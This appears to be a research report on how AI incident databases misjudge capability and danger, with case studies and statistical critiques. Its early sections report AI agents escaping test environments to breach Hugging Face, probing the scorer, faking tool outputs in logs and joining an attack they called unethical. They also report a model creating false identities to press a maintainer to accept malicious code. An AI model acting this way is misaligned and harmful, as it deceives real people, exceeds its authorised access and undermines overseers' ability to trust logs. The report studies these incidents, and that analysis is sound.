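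Most of what the agents did also can't be credited to a public model, because around 95 per cent of them were copies of an internal research model. About 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, but METR's investigators couldn't run it to compare the two.

It is harder to judge how difficult the target was. One agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet, which probably made the early stages easier. The agents still had to find their own way into the servers and then move between them. METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security damage.

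OpenAI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this. OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the safeguards around its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the breach is much better evidence of what the models can do than of the risk when ordinary customers use them.

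The breach also revealed a strong propensity among the agents to join in. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part to help the group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined the attack.

The 700 attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered in the tens of thousands. That percentage understates the agents' propensity to join, because most never found the board and so had no opportunity. The 90 per cent figure applies to agents that were already cooperating to cheat and had others encouraging them. One researcher told METR's team that the models' training had included cooperation with other agents in some situations, which may explain part of the behaviour.

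Poor containment turned the incident into a breach of another company. The shared software store was not designed to keep its users apart, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. With better isolation, models with the same abilities and tendencies might have done no damage to Hugging Face.

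### The UK institute's 122 runs

Public incident records almost never include the number of times an incident could have happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could provide that number after an evaluation in July 2026, because it knew how many tests it had run. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents also took unauthorised action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

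| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The second column is needed to tell whether Mythos 5 had more incidents only because AISI tested it more. Mythos 5 had more runs than Sol, but not nearly enough to explain nine incidents against one. If every run were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the incident rate would be roughly 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 per cent for Sol. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

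The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left accounts and other material online with an offer to collaborate, and later agents found and used them, so the rates are less certain than the intervals suggest. Counting actions would be even worse, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions.

Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no real-world harm, so a severity rating based on damage would be at or near the lowest level.

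The evidence of capability is stronger than that rating suggests. Mythos 5 could plan a deception and keep it up against real people over many steps, but the incident did not show that it could persuade a careful maintainer. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so the same model might have caused a much more serious incident with a less attentive maintainer.

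The runs provide more evidence about propensity, since nobody had told the agents to deceive people. But the 21 per cent rate applies only to this test, in which AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access. It had not told the agents to avoid using that access against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

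The missing instruction may have mattered a great deal. In the simulated tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra almost entirely stopped attacking targets outside its task once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra is a different model, so this is only weak evidence about Mythos 5.

AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It also had no monitoring designed to stop them during the test. The runs are evidence of weak containment, but they don't show that the agents could defeat strong containment.

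### The records an investigator needs

News reports rarely contain enough information to separate these explanations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are failures in how it interprets that information, makes decisions or carries them out.

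Anthropic's incidents show how an explanation can move between these groups as more evidence comes in. In July, the company's explanation was mainly contextual. It thought its models had attacked real organisations largely because they had been given internet access by mistake while their instructions said they had none. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

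Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools so they can test explanations like these. Public databases usually lack this material because they depend on voluntary reports and public information, and because a user's instructions or an agent's reasoning may be private or commercially sensitive.

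Activity logs can show how much people contributed and what information the agent had at each step. Investigators can also use them to correct the first public account of an incident. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking through Hugging Face's data for answers to their test. A month later, METR's investigators, who had the transcripts, concluded that learning how the scorer worked had been the more important motive.

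But agents can interfere with logs. At least 96 of the transcripts in the METR investigation, about 7 per cent, contained tool outputs that agents had faked. The fakes that investigators found were all small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better ones. Developers therefore need to keep logs where agents cannot change them. Investigators also need time to read the logs. Most of the transcripts were too long for METR's team to read, so it relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The team found that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

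Information about an agent's tools shows what the agent could reach and whether it had to overcome a barrier to reach it. Without this information, an outsider might give the same capability rating to a model that escaped through an unknown flaw and to one that used a connection somebody had left open.

Access to the model itself is especially useful for judging propensity, because a single run may not be typical. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, but its actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

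Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic repeated the trials under the same conditions, so the models can be compared in a way the original incidents did not allow. The rates may not match the models' behaviour in real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

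Nobody has been able to run similar experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR's team that its own researchers could not use it either. The team spent six days at OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

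## How does context change the rating of the same capability?

The same AI capability can lead to many recorded incidents or almost none, depending on how people use the system and who keeps track of the results. This can make the weaker of two systems look more dangerous. For example, if criminals use two systems for the same kind of attack, a cheap and popular one may lead to more recorded incidents than a much better one that few people can get.

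| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 100 |
| Share of successes that do damage | 50% | 25% |
| Damaging attacks | 100 | 25 |
| Share of damaging attacks reported | 40% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 10 |

System B is ten times as capable as system A per attempt, but its incident count makes it look four times safer. If criminals used it as often as system A, it would cause 200 recorded incidents. Dividing incidents by attempts ranks the systems correctly, but makes B look only five times as capable, because its successes are half as likely to do damage.

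This example assumes that people report the same share of damage from both systems, but in reality that share varies too. The next table lists the main distortions in the order they occur, using the earlier formula R = N × s × d × r, where N is the number of attempts, s is the chance of success, d is the share of successes that do damage, and r is the share of those that are reported.

| Factor | Term affected | Makes the system look more dangerous | Makes it look less dangerous |
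|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | N | Heavy use | Light use |
| Who has access | N and s | Criminals can use it | Only vetted customers can use it |
| Safeguards | N and s | Weak or switched off | Strong |
| Strength of targets | s and d | Poor defences | Good defences |
| Speed of response | d | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
| Detection | r | Thorough monitoring | Little monitoring |
| Attribution to AI | r | AI's role is obvious | AI's role is hidden |
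| Willingness to disclose | r | A legal duty or an open company | Fear of blame |
| Press interest | r | New or shocking harm | Familiar or gradual harm |

### Before there is any harm to report

Use can grow so quickly that the number of incidents rises even as each use becomes safer. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about four and a half times a year. Over the two years, the number of incidents therefore roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. Part of the fall probably came from users learning which jobs AI does reliably, so the incident rate depends on how people use the technology as well as on the technology itself.

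Limits on access can hide a very strong capability. With their safeguards disabled or circumvented, Anthropic's Mythos-class models found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially restricted access so that defenders could fix their systems before a wider release. Restricting access reduces the number of attempted attacks at first and may also reduce the damage later, because fewer systems still have the flaws.

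When people can download a model and run it themselves, more of them can misuse it, which raises the number of incidents. But the developer has no logs of its use, so those incidents are harder to detect and trace.

Equally capable models can cause very different amounts of harm depending on their safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were of similar age and capability, but the results varied widely, apparently because their safeguards differed.

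Poorly defended targets usually make a system look more dangerous, since attacks on them succeed more often. But their owners may be less likely to notice an attack, as with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that failed attacks go unreported. Better defences therefore lower the number of reported incidents without leaving a public record of the attacks they stopped.

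How quickly a victim responds to an attack affects the severity rating more than it affects the incident count. Suppose the same attack hits two hospitals, and one restores its files in an hour while the other takes three weeks. Each attack counts as one incident, but the second does far more damage. A rating based on losses would therefore make the model used in the second attack look more dangerous, even if both attacks used the same model.

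### Six filters between a harm and a database

Even serious harm may never reach a public database. An appendix to *A pragmatic classification framework* describes six filters that an incident has to pass:

- Detection: the harm occurs and somebody can detect it.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
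- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across the six filters. If one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, 53 per cent of cases reach the database. If another has a 50 per cent chance at each, fewer than 2 per cent do. The first kind would appear in the database about 34 times as often as the second, even if both happened equally often.

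The harms that pass most easily are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, and their victims are individuals who speak English and have the means to complain. Examples include an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads online until the company issues a statement, and a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance of passing, as do terrorism-related incidents, which governments may keep quiet for security reasons.

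Slow harms that are spread over many people rarely get noticed. Suppose a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

Relying on recorded incidents is a serious problem for rating capability, because some of the incidents that are easiest to record require very little capability. A chatbot can cause a scandal with one offensive sentence, whereas a model that helps a criminal write excellent attack code may leave no evidence connecting it to the crime. A more capable system may therefore have a smaller share of its harm reported.

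Monitoring by companies only partly solves the detection problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Companies probably find it even harder to detect harm that happens away from the service, such as a fraud victim's loss.

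The last filter, scope, excludes some harms even when they are well documented. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two databases that define an incident as a single event. Harms that build up gradually, such as the loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in either. Similarly, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied records of 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which contained a child's own account, and warns that they probably undercount emotional dependency and subtle persuasion.

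### Whose incidents get recorded

A few people heavily influence what the public databases contain. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named contributors had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents by May 2024. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by the Guardian. In the AIAAIC collection, the United States accounted for 46.9 per cent of incidents and India for 2.3 per cent. Some of this difference is probably real, since American companies make and use a lot of AI, but it also reflects which newspapers the contributors read.

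The interests of the people who submit incident reports can also affect the data. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, 35 per cent of which involved large technology companies. They found seven about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspect that the focus on policing partly reflects the choices of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

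*Whose Risks Count?* uses a larger collection of 9,001 incidents from three databases and matches 1,901 of them to the financial filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. That figure leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. It also isn't evidence that these five have the most dangerous AI, because journalists follow them closely and their products have enormous numbers of users.

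Deliberate misuse makes up 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents, but in nearly half of those cases the researchers could not identify any organisation that provided or deployed the AI. Unlike a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, an anonymous deepfake scam usually isn't counted against any company or product, so a rating based on incidents will understate the danger of the model that produced it.

Companies rarely fill these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* found that they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the 163 reports labelled as official responses did not meet the database's definition. Many contained reactions from victims, campaigners or legislators.

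Filings are also biased toward risks that matter to investors, because American companies have to disclose them. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet had already warned investors about the first type of risk, but it did not mention the second type before or after the incident.

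Across the whole sample, companies likewise disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Adding filings to news reports would therefore provide more information about failures that cost companies money, but very little about harms to the public.

### Why a careful developer can look worse

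A developer that looks harder for misuse will usually report more of it. Suppose one company's model is misused 1,000 times and another's 3,000 times. If the first company finds and reports 60 per cent of its cases and the second only 5 per cent, they will report 600 and 150. The first will look four times worse, although its model was misused a third as often.

Something similar happened with reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a tipline for reporting child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

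When the figures for the first half of 2025 came out, the New York Times presented them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in that period, and not one of Amazon's involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains what had happened, drawing on an investigation by Bloomberg. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

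Amazon checked the data it was collecting for AI training against known images of child sexual abuse. It reported the matches on a form with a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies used to mean several different things. It deliberately set a low threshold for a match, so many of the reports were probably false alarms. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that Amazon removed the material before training its models.

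OpenAI came second, with 75,000 reports in the same six months. Amazon's reports mainly reflected how widely it had searched, so ranking the two companies by these figures would wrongly suggest that Amazon's AI was about five times as dangerous.

But searching widely does not guarantee useful reports. NCMEC found no actionable information in Amazon's 1.1 million reports, and child safety officials complained that the company had not explained where the material came from.

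The same records also missed a lot of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports labelled just over 11,000. The tipline therefore both overstated and understated the problem, and the two errors don't cancel because they concern different companies and material.

### When a rating changes behaviour

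An AI system's rating can change how people use it and how companies monitor it, whereas a tornado's rating has no effect on the next tornado. If officials decide that a system is dangerous and restrict it, it will probably cause less harm and then look safer. Suppose they cut the attempts made with system B from 500 to 50. Its recorded incidents would fall from ten to one, though it would be just as capable. If they then lifted the restrictions because of the low count, the harm could return.

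Incidents can lead to similar changes even without a formal rating. *Whose Risks Count?* describes how Cruise, a driverless taxi company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Facebook shut down its face recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Fewer accidents after a recall could mean the product has become safer, while a shutdown prevents incidents without changing what the software can do.

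Ratings can also discourage companies from looking for harm. In the earlier example, the careful company could cut its reported cases from 600 to 50 by monitoring as little as its competitor, without preventing any abuse. The coverage of Amazon's reports shows how reporting more can hurt a company, though it isn't evidence that any company has monitored less in response.

Public pressure can make companies safer too. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. It also cites a study in which AI companies narrowed the differences in their systems' error rates after independent auditors published them.

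These cases may have worked partly because the companies had less control over the measurements. Serious injuries are hard to overlook, and the auditors ran their own tests. But when people misuse a chatbot, the company often holds the only record of it. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that the company has prevented more of it or is looking for it less.

### Stable and shifting biases

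Some reporting errors matter less when an analyst compares the same source over time. For two years, the relationship is

change in recorded incidents = change in harmful events × change in the share recorded

where each change is the second year's figure divided by the first's. Suppose a database records 5 per cent of harmful events. If the number of events rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the recorded number rises from 50 to 100. Both counts are far too low, but they correctly show that harm doubled. *A pragmatic classification framework* favours trends over totals for this reason, provided that the method of measurement stays the same.

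If the database starts recording a different share of harmful events, the trend can be wrong as well. Suppose there are still 1,000 harmful events in the second year, but the database now records 10 per cent of them. The count again rises from 50 to 100, although harm has not changed.

A stable bias cancels out only when the analyst compares figures that share it. If newspapers always cover Tesla crashes more closely than a smaller manufacturer's, a comparison of the two manufacturers will be inaccurate. The trend in Tesla crashes may still be accurate, but even then it measures harm rather than capability.

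Reliance on English-language newspapers is probably one of the more stable biases, since the databases' sources change slowly. Many others shift:

| What changes | Example | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| A company's monitoring | Amazon's AI division went from about 84 reports a day in 2024 to over 2,000 in early 2025 | Harm seems to rise suddenly |
| The reporting form | NCMEC added an option to label files as AI-generated in October 2023 | AI's share of the harm seems to rise |
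| Disclosure habits | The share of incidents whose type of risk was missing from company filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in early 2026 | Filings seem to show more harm |
| Categories | Categories designed before modern language models would put most current incidents under "other" | New kinds of harm are hard to see, and revising the categories breaks the comparison |

One or two database entries can also distort a trend if they cover many victims. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports an attempt to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, so the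 rise mostly reflected what companies and researchers had published.

Duplicate entries can cause a subtler shift. The OECD's monitor groups news stories automatically and may treat articles more than four days apart as separate incidents. This probably splits up the stories that stay in the news longest, so the number of duplicates may rise and fall with press interest. That could distort the trend, whereas doubling every count in every year would not.

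Sudden changes such as Amazon's are relatively easy to investigate because analysts can look for a new policy or form introduced around that date. A gradual loss of press interest is harder to spot because it would look much like a gradual improvement in safety.

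## Do incident records agree with better measurements where both exist?

Researchers have closely checked one press-based incident record against official data, for self-driving cars in California. The two hardly agreed, partly because they covered different vehicles, places and kinds of event. Most other AI harms have no official record to check against. There also seems to be no published comparison between AI models' scores on cyber tests and the attacks criminals carry out using those models.

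### Two records of self-driving cars

California suits this check because it has required companies testing self-driving cars to report both collisions and mileage. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report within ten days any collision that damaged property or hurt or killed someone during testing on public roads. Companies also sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) yearly reports of how many miles their cars had driven autonomously.

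Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They grouped 75 of its incidents, from July 2014 to February 2025, by month, and could compare the monthly counts with the DMV's only from January 2019 onward. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

| Comparison | Result | Perfect agreement |
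|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 | 1 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.199 | 1 |
| Months with the same risk phase | 15.3% | 100% |
| Agreement on phase beyond chance (kappa) | 0.062 | 1 |
| Shifts in the official series also found in the database | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A correlation of 0.123 means one series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was highest, at 0.199, when the team allowed the database to run two months behind the DMV, as it might if press coverage were slow. Even that accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation, and it was not statistically significant.

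The risk phases imitate the labels that health officials use for epidemics. There are six, including "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", which means that harm continues but at a reduced level. A program chose a phase for each month from the number of incidents and whether it was rising. Some months would match by luck, so the team calculated kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

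kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of zero is no better than chance.

Official collision counts and incident counts in the AI Incident Database can move in opposite directions, as they did after Cruise withdrew its driverless taxis. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company stopped its driverless service. Cruise's officially recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The average number of self-driving incidents in the database rose over the next six months, though not by a statistically significant amount. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage.

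Aviation shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites work by van der Meer and colleagues showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as accidents became less frequent. Anyone judging air safety by the amount of coverage could have missed much of the improvement.

### Different vehicles, places and crashes

The two Californian series did not cover the same events, so they would have differed even if the AI Incident Database had recorded everything it was supposed to.

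| | DMV reports | Sample from the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Place | California | California and elsewhere |
| Technology | Self-driving cars with state permits | Also Tesla's driver assistance and the Waze navigation app |
| Events | Collisions | Also near misses, software faults and misleading claims |
| What gets an event in | Any property damage, injury or death | A published report that somebody submits |

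Tesla's incidents could have made a considerable difference. Agarwal and Nene found 39 Tesla incidents in the whole database, more than for any other company that had deployed AI, and 12 for Cruise. Abraham and colleagues don't classify Tesla's cars as self-driving because a person has to supervise them.

The difference in severity may matter even more. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a separate federal reporting scheme, under which companies have reported about 2,000 crashes of self-driving vehicles nationally since 2021. Of these, 218 caused injuries and two caused deaths. Only seven of the injury crashes were serious. A database could therefore record every serious crash and still correlate poorly with a monthly count made up mostly of minor ones.

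Small numbers also weaken the correlation. The DMV's 793 reports come to about 11 a month if they cover the same period, whereas the database averaged about 0.8 incidents a month between late 2020 and late 2024. If the database had drawn its incidents at random from the official reports, and the monthly official count had a standard deviation of five, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The actual correlation is lower, so press interest or the differences in coverage probably reduced it further.

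A better check would match individual crashes to database records, as Wurman's team matched individual tornadoes to their official ratings. Unlike monthly totals, the matched records could show what share of collisions reached the database and whether the database included most of the serious ones.

### Problems in the calculations

According to the paper, the two series overlap for 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. The percentages are based on 85 months, since 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3 per cent. The extra 11 may be later months for which the team had no incident data, and which the program counted as months with no incidents. If so, removing them would raise kappa only to about 0.07, assuming the mix of official phases stayed about the same. The conclusion would probably still hold, but the exact figures need checking.

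The comparison of phases has a more basic weakness. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the program labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series had at least one collision every month and never got that label, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is slightly better than the headline result, but still poor.

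Many of the labels also depend on an arbitrary cut-off. A cut-off below 0.5 standard deviations changes the label for 26 months, a fifth of the full series, from "endemic and mitigated" to "endemic and unmitigated". The paper gives the cut-off as 0.3, but its published totals match a cut-off of 0.5 or higher.

Even the two matching shifts are weak evidence that the records agree. The program searched for dates when the average level of each series changed.

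| Series | Dates of shifts |
|---|---|
| DMV | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |
| AI Incident Database | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |

These dates all fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the program probably checked only every fifth month. That would leave 14 possible dates in the 74 months. Three of these chosen at random would match at least two of the DMV's five about 27 per cent of the time.

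The correlation does not depend on phases or shifts. It shows that the database's monthly count is a poor substitute for the official one, but not how well the database covers serious crashes.

### Did driving become safer?

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven to find out whether the number of incidents reflected worse driving or just more driving. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database had 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million miles to California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 a month. They take this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects the growth of self-driving fleets rather than rising danger.

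But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 0.065 a month to a rise of 0.019. A rise of 0.019 a month would add about 0.9 incidents per million miles over four years, more than half the average rate. The result is consistent with safer driving, no change, or substantially more dangerous driving.

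The calculation also divides incidents from several places and kinds of vehicle by miles from California alone. Those miles are incomplete because the DMV required mileage reports only for cars operating under testing permits. Companies need a separate deployment permit to run a commercial service. Waymo, which has one, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. That period extends beyond the study's, but the study probably missed many of Waymo's miles. If the missing miles increased over time, the true rate fell faster than the calculated rate. Abraham and colleagues may well be right about the trend, but their figures don't establish it.

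### Gaps in the official record

California's rules on reporting collisions also applied only to testing, so companies sent the DMV crash reports from their commercial services voluntarily. Even required reports can be misleading. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the October 2023 crash but paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian.

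California rules adopted in April 2026 extend collision reporting to commercial services and require companies to report total miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Researchers who repeat the comparison in a few years should have a better standard to use.

Even complete collision reports would measure harm rather than driving ability. The California State Assembly cites research finding that 58 per cent of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The driver behind may have been entirely at fault in some of them, but federal regulators also investigated whether Cruise's cars were causing rear-end collisions by braking too hard. A crash count doesn't show how many collisions had each cause.

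### Can experts get more from the press record?

Abraham and colleagues argue that informed people can still draw sound conclusions from the AI Incident Database. They removed Tesla's incidents and those outside California, then read the remaining reports for signs of major changes in how companies were using self-driving cars. They picked out three:

- Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016
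- a Cruise crash in June 2022, as the company was expanding
- the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal.

They say this identified two of the most important shifts in the official series. The closest official dates are December 2021 and August 2023, so the matches are off by about six months and two months. The Waymo event is too early to check, and nothing on the list is close to the other three official shifts.

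This was a weak test because the authors did the reasoning themselves instead of convening a panel of experts. The same paper contains the official results, so they may have known which dates they hoped to find. A proper test would give several experts the press reports without the DMV data, then score their answers against that data.

The reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents mainly reflects how many miles the cars drive. This may be reasonable for a company that wants to stay in business, but analysts who assume it can't use the same incidents to discover that a car has become less safe. The authors acknowledge that they identified changes in use rather than in underlying risk.

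This approach may be useful when a few known companies run every vehicle and journalists cover their expansion. It would be harder to apply to fake images or fraud, where many users are anonymous.

### Incidents involving children and safety benchmarks

Researchers could also compare incidents with benchmark scores. Jiao, Chen and colleagues classified what went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children. Their paper is titled *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, but they did not run any benchmarks or compare the incidents with existing scores.

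Most of the incidents (1,143) came from the OECD's monitor, with 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two people coded each incident by the harm to the child, any wider harm to society, and the failure most directly responsible.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, deployment or oversight | 779 | 59% | A companion chatbot that encourages emotional dependence |
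| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Students who make fake nude images of classmates |
| The model or other technical parts | 196 | 15% | A weapons detector that mistakes a bag of chips for a gun |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | A leak of private information |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is not enough to anticipate the harms most often recorded for children. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then killed himself. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time could pass every message in such a conversation and miss the user's growing dependence.

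The case shows that many benchmarks don't cover some serious harms. The study can't show how common this is, or whether models with better scores cause less harm. To find out, researchers would need to know which model was involved in each incident, how it had scored before release, and how much children used it. The study did not record which company made or deployed the AI, so researchers would have to go back to the original reports to add the scores.

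The small share of incidents caused by technical failures could mean that benchmarks work well on the failures they cover, so it isn't evidence that benchmarks are failing. Suppose that, without testing, there would be 1,000 incidents from technical failures and 1,000 from bad deployment. If benchmarks helped developers prevent 80 per cent of the first group, technical failures would account for only 200 of the remaining 1,200 incidents, or 17 per cent.

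The shares also depend on how the coders separated a model from its setting. Snap's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the researchers treat this mainly as a failure to respect the context. Someone else might call it a model failure, because a benchmark could give the model a user's age and check its answers.

The coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as improper and malicious use, so the totals in the table may be more reliable than this figure suggests.

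### Cyber tests and real attacks

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like the Californian one for cyberattacks. It would have to compare a model's test results with the number of attacks that people attempted with it and the number that succeeded. In AISI's tests, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from roughly 10 per cent to 50 per cent in two years. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which reports these figures, warns that the available measures do not share a scale or estimate the probability of real incidents.

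Records of real attacks are too incomplete to compare with test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of attackers using AI comes mainly from incident reports and security companies' investigations. These sources rarely show with confidence whether AI caused a trend. The test results may also be out of date by the time an attack happens, because outside groups have reportedly got better results from some models than pre-release tests did by giving the models better tools and instructions.

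The "subsequent attacks" in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) were experiments, not crimes. AI systems attacked and repaired software in five test environments, using flaws that had no published solutions. Average scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in the other three. The systems also differed in what they did best.

| Model | Attack score | Repair score |
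|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.133 | 0.233 |

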